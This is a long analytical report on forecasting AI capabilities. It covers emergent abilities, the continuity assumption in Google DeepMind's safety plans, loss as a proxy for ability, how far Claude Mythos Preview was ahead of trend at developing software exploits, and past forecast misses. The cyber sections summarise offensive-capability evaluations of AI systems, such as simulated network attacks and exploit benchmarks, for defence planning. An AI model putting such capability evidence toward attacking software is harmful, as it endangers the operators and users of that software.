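We can also use the formula in reverse, to estimate accuracy per digit from the success rate on whole answers. If we treat the answer to a three-digit addition as three digits, the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which got 8% of answers right, got about 43% of digits right. The full version, which got 80% of answers right, got about 93% of digits right. The tenfold increase in correct answers therefore corresponds to roughly a doubling in accuracy per digit.

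Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A system with a 3% success rate has a better than even chance of getting every question wrong on a 20-question test, and the testers would then record that it lacked the ability altogether.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on multiplication and addition problems, using models from the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong characters instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. When they kept the strict marking but set many more questions, even the smallest models beat chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. They also created "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough score.

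Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that larger models within the small range assigned more probability to the right answers, even though their scores stayed flat. But they could not use this improvement to predict how large a model would have to be before its scores rose sharply.

The formula is also an approximation, and Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote that its independence assumption is false. Suppose each problem has ten steps, and a system gets every step right on 90% of problems and every step wrong on the rest. Its accuracy per step is 90%, but it completes 90% of the problems, not the 35% given by the formula. An agent that checks its own work also breaks the assumption. If it catches and fixes half its mistakes, accuracy per step rises from 90% to 95%, and success on ten steps rises from 35% to 60% with no change to the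 underlying model.

### Jumps that survive a change of score

Some jumps remain under smoother scoring. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested models on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, at many points during training. They scored the results in three ways, two of which gave credit for the probability the model assigned to the right answer. Under all three, performance started to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

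A model's performance also depends on luck in training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares copies of the same model that differ only in the random numbers used in training. On an addition task, the copies fell into distinct clusters even under a continuous score. According to a survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the average over many such copies can change gradually with scale while the individual copies remain split. A company that trains one very large model has only one such copy, so a forecast that is right about the average can still be badly wrong about that model.

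*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output shifted abruptly at the same point in training, while the loss curve showed nothing unusual. The measures were things like word length and vocabulary, so this is weaker evidence about useful skills.

A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases of emergence but not all, which seems right. But much of the evidence for real jumps comes from small models or from within a single training run, while forecasters mostly want to know how one released system will differ from the next.

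### How well can developers predict scores?

Average performance across many tasks is fairly predictable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, cites two encouraging results. One team predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within 1 percentage point, using a twentieth of that model's computing power. Another extrapolated scores on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 points.

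Results for individual tasks are mixed. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a predictable curve as the pretraining budget grows. Lourie, Hu and Cho are less optimistic in *Scaling laws are unreliable for downstream tasks* (2025). *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarizes this research as finding that only a minority of such curves extrapolate reliably.

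*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that scores on some tasks rise steadily with scale, while others level off or get worse. Its method trains a neural network to continue the curve from a model's earlier scores and losses, instead of using a fixed formula. Across 66 tasks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve. But the method has much less information to use when every earlier score is zero, which is the case that worries people most.

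*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the high end of what models with a given amount of pretraining can reach after further training, rather than predicting a single score. That estimate is probably more useful for planning defences, because an attacker will pick the best system available.

All these methods predict scores on existing tests from quantities the developer knows. An outsider forecasting a rival's capabilities next year must also guess the rival's budget and training methods.

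### When only complete success counts

Smooth underlying progress may be little comfort to a defender. A software exploit, such as those that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview wrote, either works or doesn't, and one false step invalidates a proof. Shah and colleagues concede that the all-or-nothing score is often the one people care about. They add that finding a smoother score after a jump may just be hindsight.

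Suppose an agent needs ten correct steps to break into a system, and its accuracy per step starts at 70% and rises by 5 points every three months. After six months, its success rate has risen from 3% to 11%. A forecaster who draws a straight line through those two results expects it to reach 50% about 30 months later, but it takes only 8. The agent reaches 50% about 22 months earlier than forecast, even though its accuracy per step has risen at a constant rate.

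A forecaster who tracked accuracy per step would get the date right, provided they knew that a 50% success rate on ten steps requires 93.3% accuracy on each step. If the attack takes thirty steps, the required accuracy is 97.7%. Someone who noticed that the success rate was roughly doubling every three months would also come close, so a better curve can sometimes make up for a crude score. But with a short test, the early results might all have been zero, leaving no curve to fit.

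The threshold is lower for anyone who can easily retry. At 80% accuracy per step, an agent completes the ten-step task only about one time in ten, but it has a 68% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. Retrying helps most when success is easy to recognise. A proof-checking program can reject thousands of bad proofs with little computation, and some attackers can test their exploits on their own copy of the software before using them.

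Retrying also helps defenders, because a developer who runs each test a thousand times before release can detect a success rate well below 1%. A rival or government without access to unreleased systems may know only that last year's version failed and this year's succeeds. Progress that the developer measured as gradual can therefore look sudden to everyone else.

### Google DeepMind's case for continuity

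Google DeepMind bases its safety plans on the assumption that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps as long as the inputs, such as computing power, data and research effort, grow gradually. Shah and colleagues call this approximate continuity. If it holds, a developer can test its safety measures on each generation of systems and prepare for the next few, without having to be ready for arbitrarily powerful AI at any moment.

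Their argument starts with other technologies. When thousands of people work on a problem, overall progress is usually the sum of many small advances, and a breakthrough on one part leaves the other parts as bottlenecks. Katja Grace and colleagues searched the history of technology for exceptions. They found several advances that each equaled more than a century of progress at the previous rate, but they had to search widely. Grace concluded that the chance of such a jump in AI is fairly low.

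Shah and colleagues report that scores on broad sets of AI tests have tended to rise smoothly with computing power. Most reported jumps on single tasks are smaller than 50 percentage points, and performance almost never goes from chance to above 90% in one step of scaling. The two exceptions they name are GPT-3 on a set of maths word problems and GPT-4 on a task that researchers had chosen to trip up language models. In both cases, developers had increased the computing power used for training about tenfold or more, which they rarely do in one step.

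This is decent evidence that an ordinary increase in scale won't turn a system that can do almost nothing into one that can do almost everything. Many other kinds of surprise are still possible. Shah and colleagues say they can tolerate sudden gains that are not too large, too frequent or too general.

A jump from 3% to 50% on a dangerous task would fit within those limits. They think moderate jumps are less worrying because the most severe harms require an AI to carry out complex plans reliably. That argument is weaker for attacks that someone can repeat until one works. They also expect a jump in one skill to do limited damage because the system's other weaknesses will limit it, but a skilled human attacker could make up for some of them.

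DeepMind's assumption puts no limit on how fast capability grows in calendar time. If AI systems take over AI research, research effort could multiply within months. Capability might then jump when plotted against time, while rising smoothly with research effort. A forecast that assumes a fixed doubling time in months would fail even though DeepMind's assumption held.

People may also find new ways to use systems that are already on sale. Shah and colleagues say this could be destabilizing if the technique works through ordinary customer access, because users everywhere would gain abilities that had never been tested for safety. They also consider it unlikely, but don't rule out, that a new training method will perform much better from the start.

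### Equal loss, unequal ability

DeepMind's assumption is about inputs, so it is only useful to forecasters who count all of them. They may be tempted to use pretraining loss as a shortcut. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes using this loss to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and the post includes the company's own loss measurements.

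Pretraining loss does not capture every difference in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 on the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loss figures come from Pachocki's post. Epoch AI's table lists o3 at 147, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. The discrepancy may come from a change in how Epoch calculates the index, which Barry (2026) describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

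Either way, the gap is at least 20 points. At the 6 points a year typical of systems before reasoning models, a gain that size would have taken over three years, but OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o.

Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure. OpenAI keeps the details secret, but the best guess in AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* is that the company makes its reasoning models by further training existing base models, such as GPT-4o, on problems whose answers a computer can check. If OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4o's base model, that would explain why the two had about the same loss.

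Reinforcement learning may not explain all of the improvement. Epoch AI points out that developers began using it more heavily around the same time they started letting systems reason step by step and use more computing power on each answer. Comparing two finished products can't show how much each change contributed.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Anyone judging progress by loss alone would have thought that the company had made almost none. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, when the same method could have led people to overestimate progress.

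In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov (2026) estimates how much models improve in ways that loss doesn't capture. Ivanov fitted a line to 19 downloadable reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to predict a model's ECI from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with the same loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year. That is 52% of the best downloadable models' overall rate of improvement, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov thinks the figure may not apply to the leading companies' private models.

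Even a perfect forecast of loss would therefore have missed about half the progress in this group. It would not have shown which skills were coming either. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Du and colleagues did find levels of loss at which exam performance began to improve sharply, but only by testing models that were already trained.

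## How far ahead of trend was Claude Mythos Preview in cybersecurity?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI system that was far better than earlier ones at attacking software. It is the best-documented capability surprise in a released system, because several groups had already been measuring AI's cybersecurity skills. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at developing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), according to the best public estimate. It is much less clear whether it was also ahead at finding the flaws.

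### Why Anthropic limited access

Anthropic did not offer Mythos Preview to the general public. Its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners that received access, along with over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic gave them up to $100 million of free usage so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable system. It expected such abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and it wanted better safeguards before any wider release. By October 2026, it was letting security professionals apply for access to its most capable models, including a successor, Claude Mythos 5.1.

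Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the company "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview for its hacking skills. They attribute these skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

Outsiders can't check how Anthropic trained the system, but in the same month OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another general-purpose system, did almost as well on some of the same tests. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the testers saw this result, too, as a by-product of general progress. If they are right, forecasters can't treat cyber skill as a separate quantity with its own steady growth rate, because any large advance in general-purpose AI may also improve hacking skills.

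### How the UK's trend line changed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that had tracked AI's cyber skills since 2023, ran the tests. It measures time horizons, mostly at an 80% success rate, on tasks where the AI has to find and exploit weaknesses in a small, self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

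AISI's tests had become too easy to measure how far ahead of trend Mythos Preview was. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. Without the limit, the success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

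The token limit also affects the apparent growth rate, since newer systems make better use of additional tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increases the best systems' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend line for systems released over the previous year also becomes about 60% steeper. That change would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months. AISI concludes that the doubling rate is "not a fixed property of frontier cyber progress".

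Other researchers had already published different doubling times. In June 2025, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five cyber benchmarks and found a doubling time of about five months, much shorter than AISI's estimate that November. Shortly before the Mythos announcement, Lyptus Research found doubling times of 9.8 months using data since 2019 and 5.7 months using data since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

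| Estimate | Doubling time | Implied growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, data since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus Research, data since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Peters, June 2025 | about 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

A forecaster who had used Peters's rate would not have needed AISI's February revision, but would still have been surprised by Mythos Preview. Having the right rate also did not ensure the right level. Peters put the best systems' 50% horizon at six minutes in June 2025, which implies about 18 minutes by February 2026 at that rate. Lyptus tested the best systems from that month and found a horizon of about three hours. Much of this tenfold gap probably comes from differences in testing, because Peters gave each system a single attempt at a task, while Lyptus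 allowed two million tokens.

### Seven months ahead at developing exploits

The most careful estimate of the lead comes from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single score, using a modified version of the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It then compared each system's score with a straight trend line starting in early 2025.

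Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of this line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Even a 3-month lead would be a substantial surprise, but 3 months and 13 months are very different situations for a planner.

The estimate mainly reflects offensive ability, because most of the benchmarks test exploit development and only one is explicitly about defence. Much of the gain comes from large jumps on four sets of tests, so a different selection of tests could have produced a different lead over the trend.

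One of the four is ExploitGym, which tests whether an AI can turn 898 known flaws into working exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on 15. The benchmark's creators estimate that only 60% to 70% of the flaws can be exploited in the required way. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as a perfect score, which raises Mythos Preview's result from 17% to 27%. It found that its conclusions were not sensitive to this choice, as long as the maximum was at least 50%.

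Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6, which was only two months older than Mythos Preview, had a success rate close to zero at developing exploits by itself. Part of the jump could come from the scoring, since most exploit tests are all-or-nothing. But the jump also appears on ExploitBench, another of the four, which divides the work into 16 abilities and gives credit for each. According to Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview was the only system tested that could reliably get through the harder stages.

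Mythos Preview's lead in general capability was perhaps smaller than its lead in cybersecurity. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* claims that Anthropic made half a year of progress in two months, and if that is right, the general lead was roughly four months. The two leads come from different trend lines, so the comparison is rough, but we would expect a larger jump in cybersecurity because every step has to work.

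### Why some tests showed no lead

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a system with similar cyber skills. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported AISI's results on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. GPT-5.5 also beat Mythos Preview on a range of shorter tasks.

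These results made Anthropic's claims look exaggerated. Some critics dismissed the access restrictions as a publicity move, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Others pointed out that no cyber catastrophe had followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5.

But AISI had tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, saved before Anthropic finished developing it. Anthropic's partners received a stronger version. In AISI's later tests, a newer checkpoint completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed a second simulation, based on an industrial control system, that no AI system had completed before.

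By then, AISI's figure for GPT-5.5 on the first simulation was 3 of 10. Two equally good systems could easily score 6 and 3 by luck, so this test alone does not prove that Mythos Preview was better. Epoch AI's wider set of results is more convincing. On its index, the early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5 and the April version was well ahead, so people who saw no difference may have been describing the early version.

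The other problem was that many benchmarks were saturated, meaning the best systems had almost reached the maximum score. If two systems both solve nearly every task, the test can't show which is better. The highest achievable score may also be below 100%, because some tasks contain mistakes. Epoch AI estimated that about 5% of the descriptions in CyberGym, a benchmark of past software flaws, were too vague for an AI to identify the right flaw.

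The gap became easier to see once researchers published ExploitBench and ExploitGym. But by September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. It scored 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months.

The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence against a jump in capability, because a system could improve enormously at AISI's tests without causing an immediate disaster. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the simulated networks had no active defenders and that the AI was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company.

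### Finding flaws is a different skill

An attacker needs to find a flaw and then exploit it. Epoch AI could not find an unsaturated benchmark for discovering flaws, so it counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Linux, publicly reported each month. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. In June, it reached about 1,500, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

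These figures are not final, because organisations add and amend severity ratings after publication. Epoch AI (2026) has since raised the earlier monthly record from about 440 to about 490. Counts can also rise without anyone getting better at finding flaws, because reporting habits change. Epoch AI notes that Linux began filing reports for thousands of routine bug fixes in 2024.

A more serious problem is that people were searching much harder for flaws, which would have turned up more of them even with an older system. Anthropic was paying for up to $100 million of usage, and OpenAI had its own programme. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June, announced that about 150 organisations were joining the original 50 or so.

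The rise also began too early for Mythos Preview to explain all of it. Vulnerability counts from twenty large technology companies were already climbing in February, according to Poleg's *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors*. Some partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the April announcement, so it may have contributed in March, but probably not in February.

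Isolating Mythos Preview's skill requires comparing it with older tools on the same software. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, came close to making this comparison. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, but only one was real, and it was minor. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than the AI tools the project had used before.

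Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI was already very good at finding flaws. That seems reasonable, but curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, and several tools had already searched it for flaws. If very few were left, even a much better system would have found little.

XBOW, a security company, saw a clearer improvement. The Decoder reports that in XBOW's tests, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. XBOW called the model's precision unprecedented for the number of tokens it used. But those tokens are expensive, and giving GPT-5.5 more time was often at least as effective and cost less, so Mythos Preview's advantage shrinks or disappears for a buyer with a fixed budget.

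AISLE, a security startup, argued that small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because recognising a flaw is easier than discovering it in a large program. The newsletter Resilient Cyber describes a test in which the security company Semgrep found that discovering flaws was orders of magnitude harder than verifying them.

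Mythos Preview may have helped most by wasting less of people's time on false reports. Of the 1,752 findings rated as serious that Anthropic or outside security firms reviewed, 1,587 (91%) were real, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*. Epoch AI thinks the system's skill at writing exploits helps, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

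Progress in finding software flaws was easier to foresee than progress in exploiting them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, argues that the latest abilities "should not have come as a surprise" because AI systems were already finding previously unknown flaws in 2025, including about 20 found by Google's Big Sleep agent. This is a good argument about finding flaws, but it does not explain how systems went from almost never producing a working exploit to doing so regularly.

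A jump in only one of the skills can cause a jump in complete attacks. Suppose an AI finds a usable flaw in 60% of programs and can exploit 2% of the flaws it finds. It succeeds against 1.2% of programs. If its success at exploiting flaws rises to 40%, it succeeds against 24% of programs, a twentyfold increase. If it had instead improved at finding flaws, from 60% to 90%, it would succeed against only 1.8%. A forecaster who tracked only how many flaws AI was finding would have had little warning of the twentyfold increase.

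### Did later systems follow a faster trend?

In May 2026, AISI said it was unclear whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. Evidence from later systems makes an isolated break less likely but doesn't settle the question.

CyScenarioBench, a benchmark built by the security company Irregular, tests whether an AI can carry out a long cyberattack from start to finish. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of runs, and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, completed 36.7%. An improvement this modest would be unsurprising if Mythos Preview had been a one-off jump.

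OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reached 59%, compared with 27% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra also solved about two and a half times as many challenges as Sol on Irregular's tests against real software and devices. In August, OpenAI had paused some internal work with Astra until it could meet stricter security requirements.

A second large advance within about five months suggests that cyber progress has become faster, or at least that jumps have become more frequent. If jumps keep coming, they will have much the same effect over a year or two as a change in rate. But nobody can convert a rise from 29% to 59% into months ahead of trend without knowing how quickly scores on this benchmark were rising before. It would be more useful to compare Astra with the pre-Mythos trend on an index that is not saturated. A lead much larger than seven months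 would point to a change in rate.

Refitting the growth rate after each release is not very informative, because one new point has little influence on a line fitted to many older ones. AISI calculated that METR's time horizons for software tasks had been doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024, and adding Mythos Preview shortened that only to 4 months. AISI's list of publications up to late October 2026 includes no estimate of the cyber doubling time newer than those from May and July.

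### What happens to a forecast with a fixed cyber growth rate

A forecaster in November 2025 who assumed that cyber time horizons would double every eight months would have expected them to be 1.5 times as long by April 2026. Using the 4.7-month doubling time, the forecaster would have expected them to be 2.1 times as long. The wrong rate therefore made the expected horizon about a quarter too short in a forecast only five months ahead.

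The jump in level caused a larger forecasting error. As a rough illustration, suppose that AISI's time horizons were as far ahead of trend as Epoch AI's index, which was seven months ahead, with an interval of 3 to 13 months. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a forecaster with the correct growth rate would still have underestimated April's time horizons by a factor of 2.8, with a range of 1.6 to 6.8.

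Over two years, the growth rate matters more than a single jump. The old eight-month doubling time implies eightfold growth and the faster rate implies 34-fold growth, which is 4.3 times as much, while a single jump still multiplies the level by 2.8. A forecaster who raises the starting level in response to Mythos Preview but keeps the old doubling time will soon forecast too low again.

Whether this should change a defender's plans depends on the deadline. On Epoch AI's trend line, a system as good as Mythos Preview at developing exploits was due around November 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that downloadable models, which people can run without the developer's safeguards, were 4 to 7 months behind the best private ones. Adding that lag to the trend-line date would have put a downloadable equivalent between March and June 2027.

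If the gap between private and downloadable models stayed the same after Mythos Preview, the expected window would move to between August and November 2026. A company that planned to finish replacing its most vulnerable software in January 2027 would have been in time under the old forecast but late under the new one. AISI cautions that downloadable models may not reproduce the recent jumps on the same schedule. In July, AISI and its US counterpart found that Kimi K3, one of the strongest downloadable models, still trailed the leading American systems.

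## How often have AI forecasts been wrong, and in which direction?

Since early 2025, most forecasters have underestimated AI's performance on tests with checkable answers, especially in mathematics. They have been more accurate about the wider economy, where most correctly expected little change. But several prominent forecasts expected too much of AI, so forecasters can seem too cautious or too credulous depending on which predictions one counts.

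Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. By Todd's rule of thumb, whatever they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

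### The mathematics surprise

In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences were asked when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054.

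On 5 September 2026, OpenAI's AI agents solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They proved that a smooth flow can reach infinite speed at some point within a finite time, a question that had been open for over 90 years. According to 凤凰网's *10000个AI分身88小时攻下千禧难题* (2026), a Chinese news report, about 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once and had the answer some 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours checking the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. By October, AI had also produced work on the Riemann hypothesis and two other prize problems, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). In November, a committee of five finished reviewing an AI proof that covers half of yet another prize problem.

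The median date of 2054 was about 28 years too late, but it still left a 50% chance of an earlier date. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains how earlier rounds of this survey produced their dates. Each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then combined the curves, making judgment calls at both steps.

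Assuming the chance was the same every year, a median of 2054 implies a chance of about 4% by September 2026 and 7% by the end of 2027. Todd had also estimated 7% by December 2027, and now calls that "woefully off". Luck could explain one solution at 4% odds, but it is a much less plausible explanation for the hundreds of other important open problems that, as Todd notes, AI had also solved by October.

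Anyone who revisited the question after 2024 would have had plenty of warning. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that in July 2025 an experimental OpenAI system solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro proved several conjectures of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proofs seemed less impressive once people found that some of the conjectures already had published solutions and that one had appeared in a 2012 Chinese selection test for the Olympiad.

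The turning point was probably May 2026, when AI disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A mathematician commenting in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) would have recommended the disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation", and bet that progress would not soon plateau. By August, *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) listed AI solutions to several questions that had been open since the 1960s. The December 2024 survey was badly out of date before OpenAI started working on Navier–Stokes.

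Forecasts of test scores were also too low. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard math problems with known answers. After joining a forecasting panel called LEAP in August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on it by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Todd got both the level and the growth rate wrong. The rate error is easiest to see in odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one, because percentages compress differences near 0 and 100. Todd forecast that the odds would rise from about 0.5 to 32 in four years, nearly tripling each year. They actually rose from 0.7 to 16 in about nine months, a gain that would have taken three years at the forecast rate.

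Todd also overestimated the gap between AI's ability to answer hard questions with known answers and its ability to have new ideas, though a gap remains. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) argues that AI can now solve a typical well-defined research problem 90% of the time without help. It reports much lower figures for a separate set of 49 FrontierMath problems, which nobody had solved when Epoch AI posed them. By autumn 2026, 10 had been solved, five by AI alone and five by people working with AI.

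Unsolved problems are unusually hard, because people have already tried and failed to solve them, so a 20% success rate doesn't refute the 90% claim. But it does show how far a forecast can go wrong if it treats a test score as a measure of research ability. A problem's importance seems to affect whether it gets solved less than one might expect. Six of the 22 problems rated only moderately interesting were solved, as was one of the three rated as potential breakthroughs.

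### Coding forecasts and noisy outcomes

Forecasts about software also tended to be too low, but by less, and it is harder to tell how much of each miss is measurement error. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40 hours. This soon looked too low because Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, but that measurement had an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

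That interval settles little, because it runs from two months behind the earlier trend in time horizons to almost two years ahead of it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months later, so the trend implied a horizon of 6.4 hours for Opus 4.6. A horizon of 12 hours is about six months ahead of the trend.

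The estimate is so uncertain because METR had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and for many of these it had estimated the human time instead of measuring it. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least once, but only four reliably. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally and relied partly on this count when raising the forecast.

Cotra's original range was probably too low. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites an extrapolation from ECI scores that puts the best 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September. The 50% horizon is always longer than the 80% horizon, and for GPT-5 it was more than five times as long. If the extrapolation is roughly right, the 50% horizon had passed 40 hours by then.

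Todd's comparison includes several other forecasts with clear deadlines.

| Measure | Who forecast it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| 80% time horizon | Todd | 6 hours by the end of 2026 (range about 5 to 9) | On track in October, in Todd's view |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
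| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd gave ranges for five formal forecasts. Three outcomes fell within the range or were on track to, and the other two forecasts, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were far too low.

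### AI 2027 and other forecasts that expected too much

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario against events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that its quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. With data up to July 2026, they raised this estimate to about 75%. An event that the scenario placed 20 months after publication would take about 31 months at the first pace and 27 at the second.

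Accuracy varied widely around that average. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best system scored 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, but its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

METR's 80% time horizon advanced 1.04 times as fast as the model behind the scenario predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve shown to the scenario's readers, because that graph contained an error. The overall grade also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo first average within each category of prediction, which gives 58% to 66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They explain why they prefer the lower figures, and they published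 the full list so that readers can choose another method.

Progress at two-thirds or three-quarters of the predicted pace is a good result for a scenario that put superintelligence less than three years away. Todd ranks it among the most accurate forecasts of the period. The scenario followed the path its forecasters thought most likely, but their median date was later, so they expected reality to lag somewhat. By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the speed-up from AI doing AI research was five months ahead of the scenario.

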